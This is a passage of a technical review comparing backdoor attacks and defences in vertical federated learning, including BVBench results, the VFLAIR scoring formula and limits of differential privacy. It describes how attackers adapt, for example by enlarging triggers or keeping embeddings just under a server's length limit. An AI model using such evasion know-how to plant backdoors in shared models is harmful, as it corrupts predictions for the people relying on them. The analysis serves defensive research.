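An attack can score below 1/C because the attacker poisons a separate model for each target. If the poisoning spoils what the model learns about the target class, the model predicts that class less often than usual. VILLAIN scored 0.04% on KUHAR while cutting main-task accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4%.

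Averaging over class pairs gives a fairer measure of an attack than testing a single pair. By default, Qiu and colleagues tried to make the model mistake aeroplanes for automobiles, and their generation attack succeeded 56.7% of the time with 30% of the features. They also tested every other pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Across all 90 pairs, the success rate ranged from 0.01% to 87.2% and averaged 20.9%.

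*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026), a study of horizontal federated learning, excludes samples that already belong to the target class. BVBench includes them, so an attack can rise at most 50 percentage points above its baseline on NUSWIDE and 94 on KUHAR.

### Nine attacks with no defence

HijackVFL is the benchmark's name for the attacks of Qiu and colleagues. BackSplitVFL adds a trigger to the embedding and limits the result to the largest size seen among honest embeddings. BAEVFL, designed for systems that encrypt their messages, puts its trigger in the raw data. The table gives the ASR as a percentage.

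| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.0 | 25.0 | 5.6 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0 | 100.0 | 72.1 | 98.8 | 87.6 | 82.0 |
| LMP | 92.0 | 69.4 | 36.4 | 58.3 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| PMP | 49.6 | 29.8 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| HijackVFL | 64.1 | 38.9 | 7.8 | 28.8 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
| LFBA | 26.3 | 21.1 | 7.9 | 78.4 | 95.1 | 98.4 |
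| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | 57.2 | 26.2 | 6.8 | 73.6 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 15.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 20.4 | 36.6 | 49.9 |
| BAEVFL | 68.1 | 27.5 | 5.6 | 27.9 | 33.3 | 70.0 |
| VILLAIN | 10.0 | 15.1 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 40.9 | 55.3 |

On the five realistic datasets, 16 of the 45 results are either below the baseline or less than five points above it. Twelve of those 16 are on Satellite and KUHAR.

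On CIFAR-10 in BVBench, VILLAIN did no better than the baseline with no defence at all. This is especially surprising because Bai and colleagues concluded that VILLAIN could resist popular defences against both privacy attacks and backdoors, and Dou and colleagues found that it often succeeded even against a defended server.

Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to their shared settings. The original VILLAIN experiments used a different image network and optimiser, a higher learning rate and a deeper top model. But a real attacker could adjust its attack to the system it had joined if it could tell whether the changes helped. BVBench measures how well published attacks transfer to a new system without such adjustments, so it probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve.

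### Eight defences

The other four defences were designed for vertical federated learning. VFLIP rebuilds suspicious embeddings from those of other clients. VFLMonitor looks for anomalies in the classes that each client's embedding points to. UBD retrains the top model to weaken the attack on one class, and GBD looks for manipulated samples at prediction time.

Each cell gives the ASR averaged over all nine attacks, followed by main-task accuracy (macro-F1), both as percentages.

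| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 / 63.7 | 20.5 / 62.8 | 49.5 / 41.9 | 73.7 / 83.7 | 82.8 / 78.1 |
| Gradient noise | 33.6 / 41.0 | 15.7 / 40.9 | 24.4 / 14.2 | 57.2 / 82.7 | 54.4 / 75.9 |
| Gradient pruning | 34.6 / 60.3 | 20.1 / 58.9 | 39.3 / 35.6 | 67.3 / 84.7 | 79.1 / 78.7 |
| Embedding normalisation | 32.9 / 54.7 | 13.6 / 57.5 | 48.2 / 42.6 | 73.8 / 84.7 | 54.0 / 76.7 |
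| Embedding dropout | 35.8 / 68.1 | 17.2 / 27.0 | 44.8 / 47.0 | 75.4 / 84.6 | 78.4 / 78.7 |
| VFLIP | 30.6 / 18.7 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 24.4 / 5.1 | 33.6 / 22.4 | 50.0 / 41.9 |
| VFLMonitor | 30.7 / 56.2 | 7.1 / 26.2 | 25.5 / 25.4 | 29.0 / 62.5 | 60.1 / 76.7 |
| UBD | 36.3 / 66.1 | 21.5 / 50.6 | 50.0 / 39.5 | 72.1 / 83.1 | 72.5 / 76.9 |
| GBD | 21.2 / 60.9 | 15.2 / 60.0 | 30.1 / 40.5 | 37.6 / 81.1 | 71.8 / 74.0 |

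Subtracting the baseline shows more clearly what each defence achieved. Each cell below gives the remaining excess over 1/C, then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 / 0 | 14.9 / 0 | 29.5 / 0 | 40.3 / 0 | 32.8 / 0 |
| Gradient noise | 8.6 / −22.8 | 10.1 / −21.9 | 4.4 / −27.6 | 23.9 / −1.0 | 4.4 / −2.2 |
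| Gradient pruning | 9.6 / −3.4 | 14.6 / −3.9 | 19.3 / −6.3 | 34.0 / +1.0 | 29.1 / +0.6 |
| Embedding normalisation | 7.9 / −9.0 | 8.0 / −5.3 | 28.2 / +0.7 | 40.4 / +1.0 | 4.0 / −1.4 |
| Embedding dropout | 10.8 / +4.4 | 11.6 / −35.9 | 24.8 / +5.1 | 42.1 / +0.9 | 28.4 / +0.6 |
| VFLIP | 5.6 / −45.0 | 0.6 / −62.5 | 4.4 / −36.7 | 0.3 / −61.3 | 0.0 / −36.1 |
| VFLMonitor | 5.7 / −7.6 | 1.6 / −36.6 | 5.5 / −16.5 | −4.3 / −21.2 | 10.1 / −1.3 |
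| UBD | 11.3 / +2.4 | 15.9 / −12.2 | 30.0 / −2.3 | 38.7 / −0.6 | 22.5 / −1.2 |
| GBD | −3.8 / −2.9 | 9.7 / −2.8 | 10.1 / −1.4 | 4.3 / −2.6 | 21.8 / −4.1 |

The simple defences had their best results on NUSWIDE. Gradient noise removed 87% of the attacks' excess and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points, while normalisation removed 88% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

Noise on the gradients can stop a client from inferring labels, but that probably doesn't explain its success here, because six of the nine attacks do not use gradients to find labels. Without a defence, the excesses of these six on NUSWIDE add up to 192 points, whereas with noise the total for all nine is only 40. Unless some attacks fell far below the baseline, the noise must have weakened several of these six. Noisy training may have changed the size of honest embeddings, so that the same trigger had less effect.

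Gradient noise did much worse elsewhere. On PTB-XL, it brought the average ASR within 4.4 points of the baseline, but accuracy fell from 41.9% to 14.2%. A model that assigned every sample to one class would score about the same if that class held 55% of the samples. On Satellite and KUHAR, noise lowered accuracy by more than 20 points and removed less than a third of the excess ASR. It was more useful on Vehicle, where it removed 41% of the excess and lowered accuracy by one point.

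Normalisation had almost no effect on Vehicle or PTB-XL. Qiu and colleagues found that it helps mainly when the attacker holds few features, which fits the difference between NUSWIDE, with five clients, and Vehicle, with two. But the attacker's share of the features cannot be the whole explanation, because normalisation removed only 36% of the excess on Satellite, with sixteen clients, and 46% on KUHAR, with two.

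Dropout did not lower the ASR on Vehicle. It raised accuracy on four of the five datasets but lowered it by 36 points on KUHAR. The gains were largest on the two smallest datasets, PTB-XL and Satellite. Dropout is a standard way to prevent overfitting, so it may have improved models that had too little data.

Of the eight defences, GBD had the best balance between preserving accuracy and reducing the ASR. It never lowered accuracy by more than 4.1 points, and on Satellite and Vehicle it brought the ASR below or near the baseline. Its average accuracy loss over the five datasets was just under three points, about the same as normalisation's, but it left less than half as much ASR above the baseline.

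### Do people get the right answer?

The table gives utility recovery, the macro-F1 on manipulated samples, as a percentage.

| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUSWIDE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 49.4 | 37.6 |
| Gradient noise | 32.4 | 22.2 | 13.5 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 38.7 |
| Gradient pruning | 47.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 39.7 | 53.2 | 39.2 |
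| Embedding normalisation | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.9 | 42.5 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Embedding dropout | 49.1 | 17.9 | 34.6 | 42.0 | 54.8 | 39.7 |
| VFLIP | 17.6 | 0.3 | 6.8 | 21.3 | 41.9 | 17.6 |
| VFLMonitor | 49.8 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 31.8 | 73.2 | 37.9 |
| UBD | 41.9 | 28.5 | 23.6 | 31.6 | 59.0 | 36.9 |
| GBD | 43.2 | 26.0 | 26.3 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 35.1 |

A simple defence has the best recovery on three of the five datasets, and normalisation has the highest average. These results suggest the opposite of Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that specialised defences have a clear advantage over general-purpose ones. GBD's average is lower than with no defence, but this comparison may be unfair because GBD was built for detection. An insurer could ask a person to review a flagged applicant, and utility recovery doesn't measure the benefit of that.

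Zhao and colleagues also say that utility recovery should approach main-task accuracy, and that no defence achieves this. The second claim is too strong for NUSWIDE, where gradient noise comes within 4.4 points of main-task accuracy and VFLMonitor within 3.5.

A small gap can also mean that the model has stopped working. VFLIP on NUSWIDE has an ASR of 50.00%, and its accuracy and utility recovery are both 41.94%. These figures are consistent with a model that assigns every sample to the larger of two classes. Such a model would have an ASR of 50% and a macro-F1 of p/(1 + p), where p is the larger class's share of the samples. The macro-F1 would be 41.94% if p were about 72%.

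### An earlier attempt at a single score

Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *VFLAIR*, combined attack success and accuracy into a defence capability score:

score = 1 / (1 + √[(1 − β) × A² + β × (M − M₀)²])

A is the attack's success rate, M is main-task accuracy with the defence, and M₀ is accuracy without it, all expressed as fractions between 0 and 1. With the default β = 0.5, both terms count equally. A perfect defence scores 1, and a defence that loses no accuracy but never stops the attack scores 0.586.

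The score does not show which of the two goals a defence has met. A defence that leaves an ASR of 30% without changing accuracy and one that stops every attack but loses 30 points of accuracy both score 0.825. Because the formula squares the change in accuracy, it penalises a gain as much as a loss. It also treats zero as the ideal ASR, so if the baseline is 50%, a defence that makes the attack ineffective without changing accuracy scores only 0.739.

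Applying the formula to BVBench's results for PTB-XL gives 0.793 for gradient noise, 0.746 for normalisation and 0.741 for no defence. Noise ranks well ahead even though it removed two-thirds of the model's accuracy.

Zou and colleagues tested 11 attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a five-class version of NUSWIDE. Only the gradient-replacement attack was a targeted backdoor, and these are its scores under several defences. MID, the paper's highest-ranked defence, limits how much information about the label an embedding contains.

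| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.0001 | 0.664 | 0.905 | 0.631 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.001 | 0.768 | 0.888 | 0.638 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.706 |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.867 | 0.728 |
| Dropping 95% of gradient entries | 0.673 | 0.890 | 0.638 |
| Dropping 99.5% of gradient entries | 0.719 | 0.888 | 0.646 |
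| MID, strength 1 | 0.908 | 0.893 | 0.733 |

On MNIST, stronger noise clearly helped. A score of 0.891 means that the ASR was at most 17%. At that score, an ASR of 17% would imply almost no loss of accuracy, while an ASR of about 10%, roughly chance level for ten classes, would imply a loss of 14 points.

On CIFAR-10, the score fell as the noise increased. Even the weakest noise scored 0.905, so the ASR was at most about 15%. The attack had hardly worked to begin with, so stronger noise could lower the ASR only a little and could still harm the model.

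Sparsification did little against the backdoor on MNIST or NUSWIDE. Zou and colleagues suggest that it keeps the large gradient entries that train the model to respond to the trigger.

Noise also ranks in the top five on MNIST and NUSWIDE by the paper's overall score. But that score is a poor guide to targeted manipulation because it averages results over four types of attack, of which two are meant to steal labels or private data and one only to make the model less accurate. *VFLAIR-LLM* (Gu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) still uses the formula to compare defences for split language models, testing them against attacks meant to recover private text and labels.

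### How far the benchmark can settle the question

BVBench avoids VFLAIR's problem by reporting the measures separately, but its main comparison tests each defence at only one strength, whereas VFLAIR tried several. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that gradients vary in size between datasets, so the same noise can be too weak for one and far too strong for another. The large loss on PTB-XL may only mean that the noise was too strong. Half as much noise might have stopped fewer attacks, or nearly as many with a much smaller loss.

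Averaging over attacks can also hide differences between them. On Satellite, gradient noise lowered the average ASR by 3.7 points, or 33 points in total over nine attacks. BackSplitVFL alone could account for this by falling from 100% to 67%. An attack that starts below the baseline can also rise towards it under a defence, which cancels out a real reduction in another attack.

This affects even the good results on NUSWIDE. With gradient noise, the remaining excess of 4.4 points could mean that every attack succeeded slightly more often than the baseline, or that eight succeeded 50% of the time and one still succeeded 90% of the time. The difference would matter a great deal to the insurer, because an attacker can choose the attack that works.

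Small differences may also be due to chance. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's ASR fell from 100% to zero within two passes through the data and returned to 100% two passes later. The defence results include no measure of variation between runs.

BVBench also leaves out added noise, rounding and top-k sparsification of embeddings, so it cannot show whether any of these three would have done better than normalisation.

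Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers have overrated both attacks and defences. The attacks do poorly on several datasets and are easy to detect when they work. To detect them, they compared the largest entry of each embedding with those seen in training. This comparison separated manipulated embeddings from honest ones almost perfectly for effective attacks, even without labels, but did only somewhat better than chance for attacks with an ASR below 20%.

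The defences protected some classes better than others. On Satellite, gradient noise, normalisation and VFLIP made attacks on the largest class more successful. When two malicious clients shared a target, most defences left the attack success rate (ASR) close to its undefended level.

The convincing evidence that many published attacks are fragile should not reassure the insurer much, because BackSplitVFL had an ASR of at least 72% on all six datasets and reached 100% on Satellite, where the attacker controlled only a sixteenth of the top model's input. The attacker must know some target-class samples, and the attack's embeddings are unusually large. Zhao and colleagues show that a check on size can detect these embeddings, but they do not test how clipping them at the server would affect accuracy and utility recovery.

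## Why privacy tools leave most of the attack in place

In most tests, noise or compression strong enough to stop an attack also made predictions for honest clients much less accurate. Perhaps an attacker needs to send less information than an honest client does, or can strengthen its signal once it knows the defence. A server trained with the defence in place may also learn the trigger despite it. Differential privacy's guarantee covers changes to only a few records, but a malicious client can change hundreds. Existing experiments support some of these explanations much better than others.

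### How much each client needs to send

Identifying one of C classes takes log₂C bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten classes. An attacker who always targets the same class needs only one bit, to signal whether the trigger is present. An honest client usually can't determine the class from its own features alone, so it has to send graded evidence for the server to combine with evidence from other clients. Heavy noise or coarse rounding should therefore destroy those gradations before the attacker's signal.

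A capacity calculation supports the attacker's half of this argument. A channel with Gaussian noise can carry at most ½log₂(1 + S/N) bits per entry, where S and N are the variances of the signal and the noise. VILLAIN's trigger shifts each entry by 0.4 standard deviations. If the server adds noise as large as the natural variation, and that variation also counts as noise because it obscures the trigger, S/N is 0.08 and 64 entries can carry up to 3.6 bits. Real messages carry less than this, but VILLAIN needs only one bit.

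The claim about honest embeddings is weaker, because they have more capacity than the task needs. Qiu and colleagues needed only four signs per client to get within about five percentage points of full accuracy on CIFAR-10. Liu, Lou and colleagues varied embedding length from a quarter of the original to four times the original (256 to 4,096 entries on CIFAR-10). Neither main-task accuracy nor the success of their triggerless attack changed much.

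A better explanation is that the attacker can choose an embedding far inside the target class's region, while many honest samples lie close to a boundary, where a small disturbance changes the prediction. The smoothing test by Bai and colleagues fits this explanation. On MNIST, when each entry kept 60% of its own value, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 93.7% and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 95.3%. At 40%, accuracy dropped to 75.0%, but the ASR was still 92.9%.

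A researcher could test this explanation by gradually raising the noise and grouping honest samples by the model's confidence in them. If the most confident honest predictions failed before the manipulated ones, the explanation would be wrong.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of the experiments on simple defences used attacks designed without those defences in mind, so the results probably make the defences look more effective than they are. An attacker can adapt in several ways. For example, Bai and colleagues raised the size of VILLAIN's trigger from 0.2 to 1 standard deviation. This increased the attack success rate, especially on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, and hardly affected accuracy on clean samples.

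The attacker can also make its embeddings more distinct. Liu, Lou and colleagues added one fully connected layer to the attacker's bottom model and left the honest clients' models unchanged. The ASR rose from 85.1% to 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 97.7% on CINIC-10. Part of the CINIC-10 gain may be chance, since the same paper also reports an ASR of 88.5% on that dataset without the extra layer.

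They also tested a defence based on the size of embeddings. Once training has settled, the server records the Euclidean length of the longest embedding each client has sent. At prediction time, it replaces any embedding longer than its sender's recorded maximum.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR with the length check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 0.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 86.1% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 36.5% |
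| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 62.8% |

A check on embedding length that takes little computation stopped nearly all the attacks on the two simpler datasets. Liu, Lou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on the other two to honest embeddings that vary more in length, which raises the limit. However, they describe no attacker that tries to stay below the limit, although an attacker knows the lengths of its own embeddings and could choose its multiplier to do so. An attacker willing to misbehave during training could also send a few very long embeddings to raise its own limit.

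BackSplitVFL shows that an attack can work with embeddings no larger than the largest honest one. But Zhao and colleagues point out that an honest embedding that large is highly unusual, and that a threshold at the 99th percentile of honest embedding sizes easily detects the attack. A good experiment would be to clip embeddings at that percentile and then let the attacker retune. If the attack success rate fell to its baseline, control of embedding size would explain most of the attack's resilience. Otherwise, the direction of the embedding must matter more.

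The clearest example of an attacker adapting to noise comes from ordinary machine learning. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) assumes an attacker who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the random values the algorithm will draw. The attacker simulates the noise many times and adjusts the poisoned records to get the best average result. This attack did better than attacks that ignored the noise, and it generally worked best when the attacker also chose carefully which records to poison.

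In one test, an attacker who could change up to 100 of 310 records tried to make a model with ε = 0.1 classify ten patients with abnormal spines as normal. The attack succeeded by the paper's criterion. A client could plan for noisy embeddings in the same way, using its own imitation of the top model. Neurotoxin already adapts to top-k in horizontal federated learning, and other attacks have adapted to rounding in image classifiers.

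### Training with the defence in place

A server that trains on noisy or rounded embeddings learns to use whatever signal remains, and that may include a trigger. It may learn the trigger quickly. When training had no defence, Bai and colleagues needed two to nine passes through the data to establish a stable backdoor, depending on the dataset.

This explanation is plausible but has little direct support. Bai and colleagues describe their noise test as preprocessing samples before they reach the model. If they added noise only at prediction time, the attack survived even though the server could not have adapted. Adaptation also can't explain why replay and the triggerless attack succeed, since they plant nothing during training. The closest support is Dou and colleagues' test of noise added only during training. VILLAIN still succeeded more than half the time, so the model must have learned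 the trigger despite the noise, though the noise may have been weak.

An experiment could settle this by applying the same defence during training only, at prediction only, and at both stages, with its strength set so that accuracy is equal in all three cases. If the ASR were no higher with the defence at both stages than at prediction only, joint training would not be helping the attacker.

### What differential privacy guarantees

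Since ε-differential privacy lets one changed record multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, k changed records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). Ma and colleagues express this as a limit on the attacker's expected cost J, a number that is never negative and that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal:

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(clean data)

Suppose that, without an attack, 8% of training runs would produce a model that puts a certain applicant in the cheapest risk band. The table shows the highest probability of this outcome that the guarantee allows after an attacker changes k records. The attack can multiply the probability of success by at most e^(kε) and divide the probability of failure by at most the same factor, and the table uses whichever limit is stricter.

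| Records changed | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.4% | 8.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

VILLAIN poisons 1% of the training samples, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. For k = 500 changed samples and ε = 1, the group-privacy factor e^(kε) is a 218-digit number, so the guarantee gives no useful protection. The true k may be much larger, because the client also swaps embeddings while it infers labels. Protection against even 500 changes would require an ε of around 0.002, but in VILLAIN's gradient-noise tests the model had already stopped working at ε = 0.1.

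Gaussian noise gives a weaker guarantee, which allows the limit to fail by a small amount δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Ma and colleagues' formula no longer rules out an attack that is certain to succeed once the attacker changes 12 records.

Strong privacy provides robustness in some cases. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) proves that a private algorithm with failure probability β tolerates on the order of log(1/β)/ε changed records, provided δ is also extremely small. It also shows that the best private algorithms for many basic statistical problems, such as estimating a mean, fail rarely enough to gain robustness this way. At ε = 1, tolerating 500 changes would require β near e^(−500), while a failure rate of 8% is enough for only two or three. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) describes a similar rule of thumb, about 1/ε records, as folklore.

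The guarantee may also cover the wrong quantity. According to *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (2023), differential privacy protects a global measure such as accuracy, whereas methods that split the training data among many models protect individual predictions. A successful backdoor barely changes main-task accuracy, so a guarantee about accuracy could hold while every sample with the trigger gets the wrong label. If the server adds noise only to the gradients it returns, its top model trains without that noise, so the guarantee doesn't limit how strongly the top model responds to a trigger.

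None of these training guarantees covers a client that behaves honestly during training and attacks at prediction time. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) closes this gap in principle, for ordinary image classifiers. It trains many models with DP-SGD, adds noise to the test input, takes a vote among the models, and calculates one guarantee for both training and prediction. The guarantee holds if the attacker adds or removes at most R training records and moves the test input by no more than a set distance. A server could enforce such a distance limit on embeddings by capping their length.

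The paper also corrects an earlier analysis that did not account for how an attacker's possible effect on each training step grows with R. Its stated limitations are that its method requires training many models and can reduce accuracy.

The paper's formula for splitting the training data among N models shows how far this is from protecting against VILLAIN. Even when the models vote unanimously, the guarantee holds only if the attacker changes fewer than N/2 records. The experiments used up to 200 models, but withstanding 500 changes would take more than 1,000, each trained on fewer than 50 CIFAR-10 images. In vertical federated learning, every client would also have to train its own part of each model.

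Noise can still weaken an attack when the formal guarantee is empty. Ma and colleagues found that even their best attacks did less damage than the theory allows, either because the noise protects better than the theory can prove or because they didn't find the strongest attacks. Cho and colleagues found that DP-SGD greatly weakened the VILLAIN attack in some of their tests. Group size therefore explains why differential privacy can't guarantee protection against a malicious client, but it doesn't by itself explain why an attack succeeds.

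Researchers could test how much group size matters in practice by varying the number of poisoned samples, with and without noise. Attacks get stronger with more poisoned samples even without a defence, so researchers would need to check whether noise helps less as the number grows. If noise helped equally at 5 samples and at 500, group size would not be the practical problem.

### When a simple defence should work

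The guarantee that a length limit gives for a linear top model extends to any number of classes and clients. Let m be the honest clients' combined lead for the correct class over the target class. Let d be the difference between the two classes' weights on the malicious client's entries. If the server limits that client's embedding to length C, the attack fails whenever

m > C × ‖d‖

Noise makes the condition harder to meet. If the noise shifts the difference between the two scores by a random amount with standard deviation s, the lead has to exceed C × ‖d‖ by about 2s for the attack to fail 98% of the time.

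The server can check the condition without knowing who is malicious. It leaves out one client at a time, measures the lead the others provide on labelled test samples, and calculates the share of samples on which the missing client could overturn that lead. This share is an upper limit on what the client could achieve at prediction time, provided the others are honest. A deeper top model would need a limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, and such limits are often too loose to be useful.

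The condition is easiest to meet when there are many clients with overlapping information, but dilution is not always enough. On a simulated financial dataset with 1,024 features and ten classes, VILLAIN had an attack success rate of 69.2% with sixteen clients, far higher than on CIFAR-10. Two attackers can also undo some of the dilution. Zhao and colleagues found that attackers with the same target reinforced each other, while those with different targets interfered with each other.

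The server can get only limited safety this way. A client improves accuracy only on samples where its embedding changes the prediction, and a dishonest embedding can change the prediction on those samples too. If the insurer made sure the health centre could always outvote the wearable maker, the insurer would have little reason to work with the wearable maker.

Even against an attacker who has to infer labels, noise on the returned gradients helps only if the classes are easy enough to separate that honest clients can still learn. Noise on embeddings also helps only if the task is easy, and only if the attacker can't enlarge the trigger.

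A length limit or the risk of getting caught could supply that last condition. Effective attacks were easy to detect in BVBench, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to use a weaker trigger, which moderate noise is more likely to disrupt. No published test seems to combine noise, a length limit and monitoring against an attacker who knows about all three.
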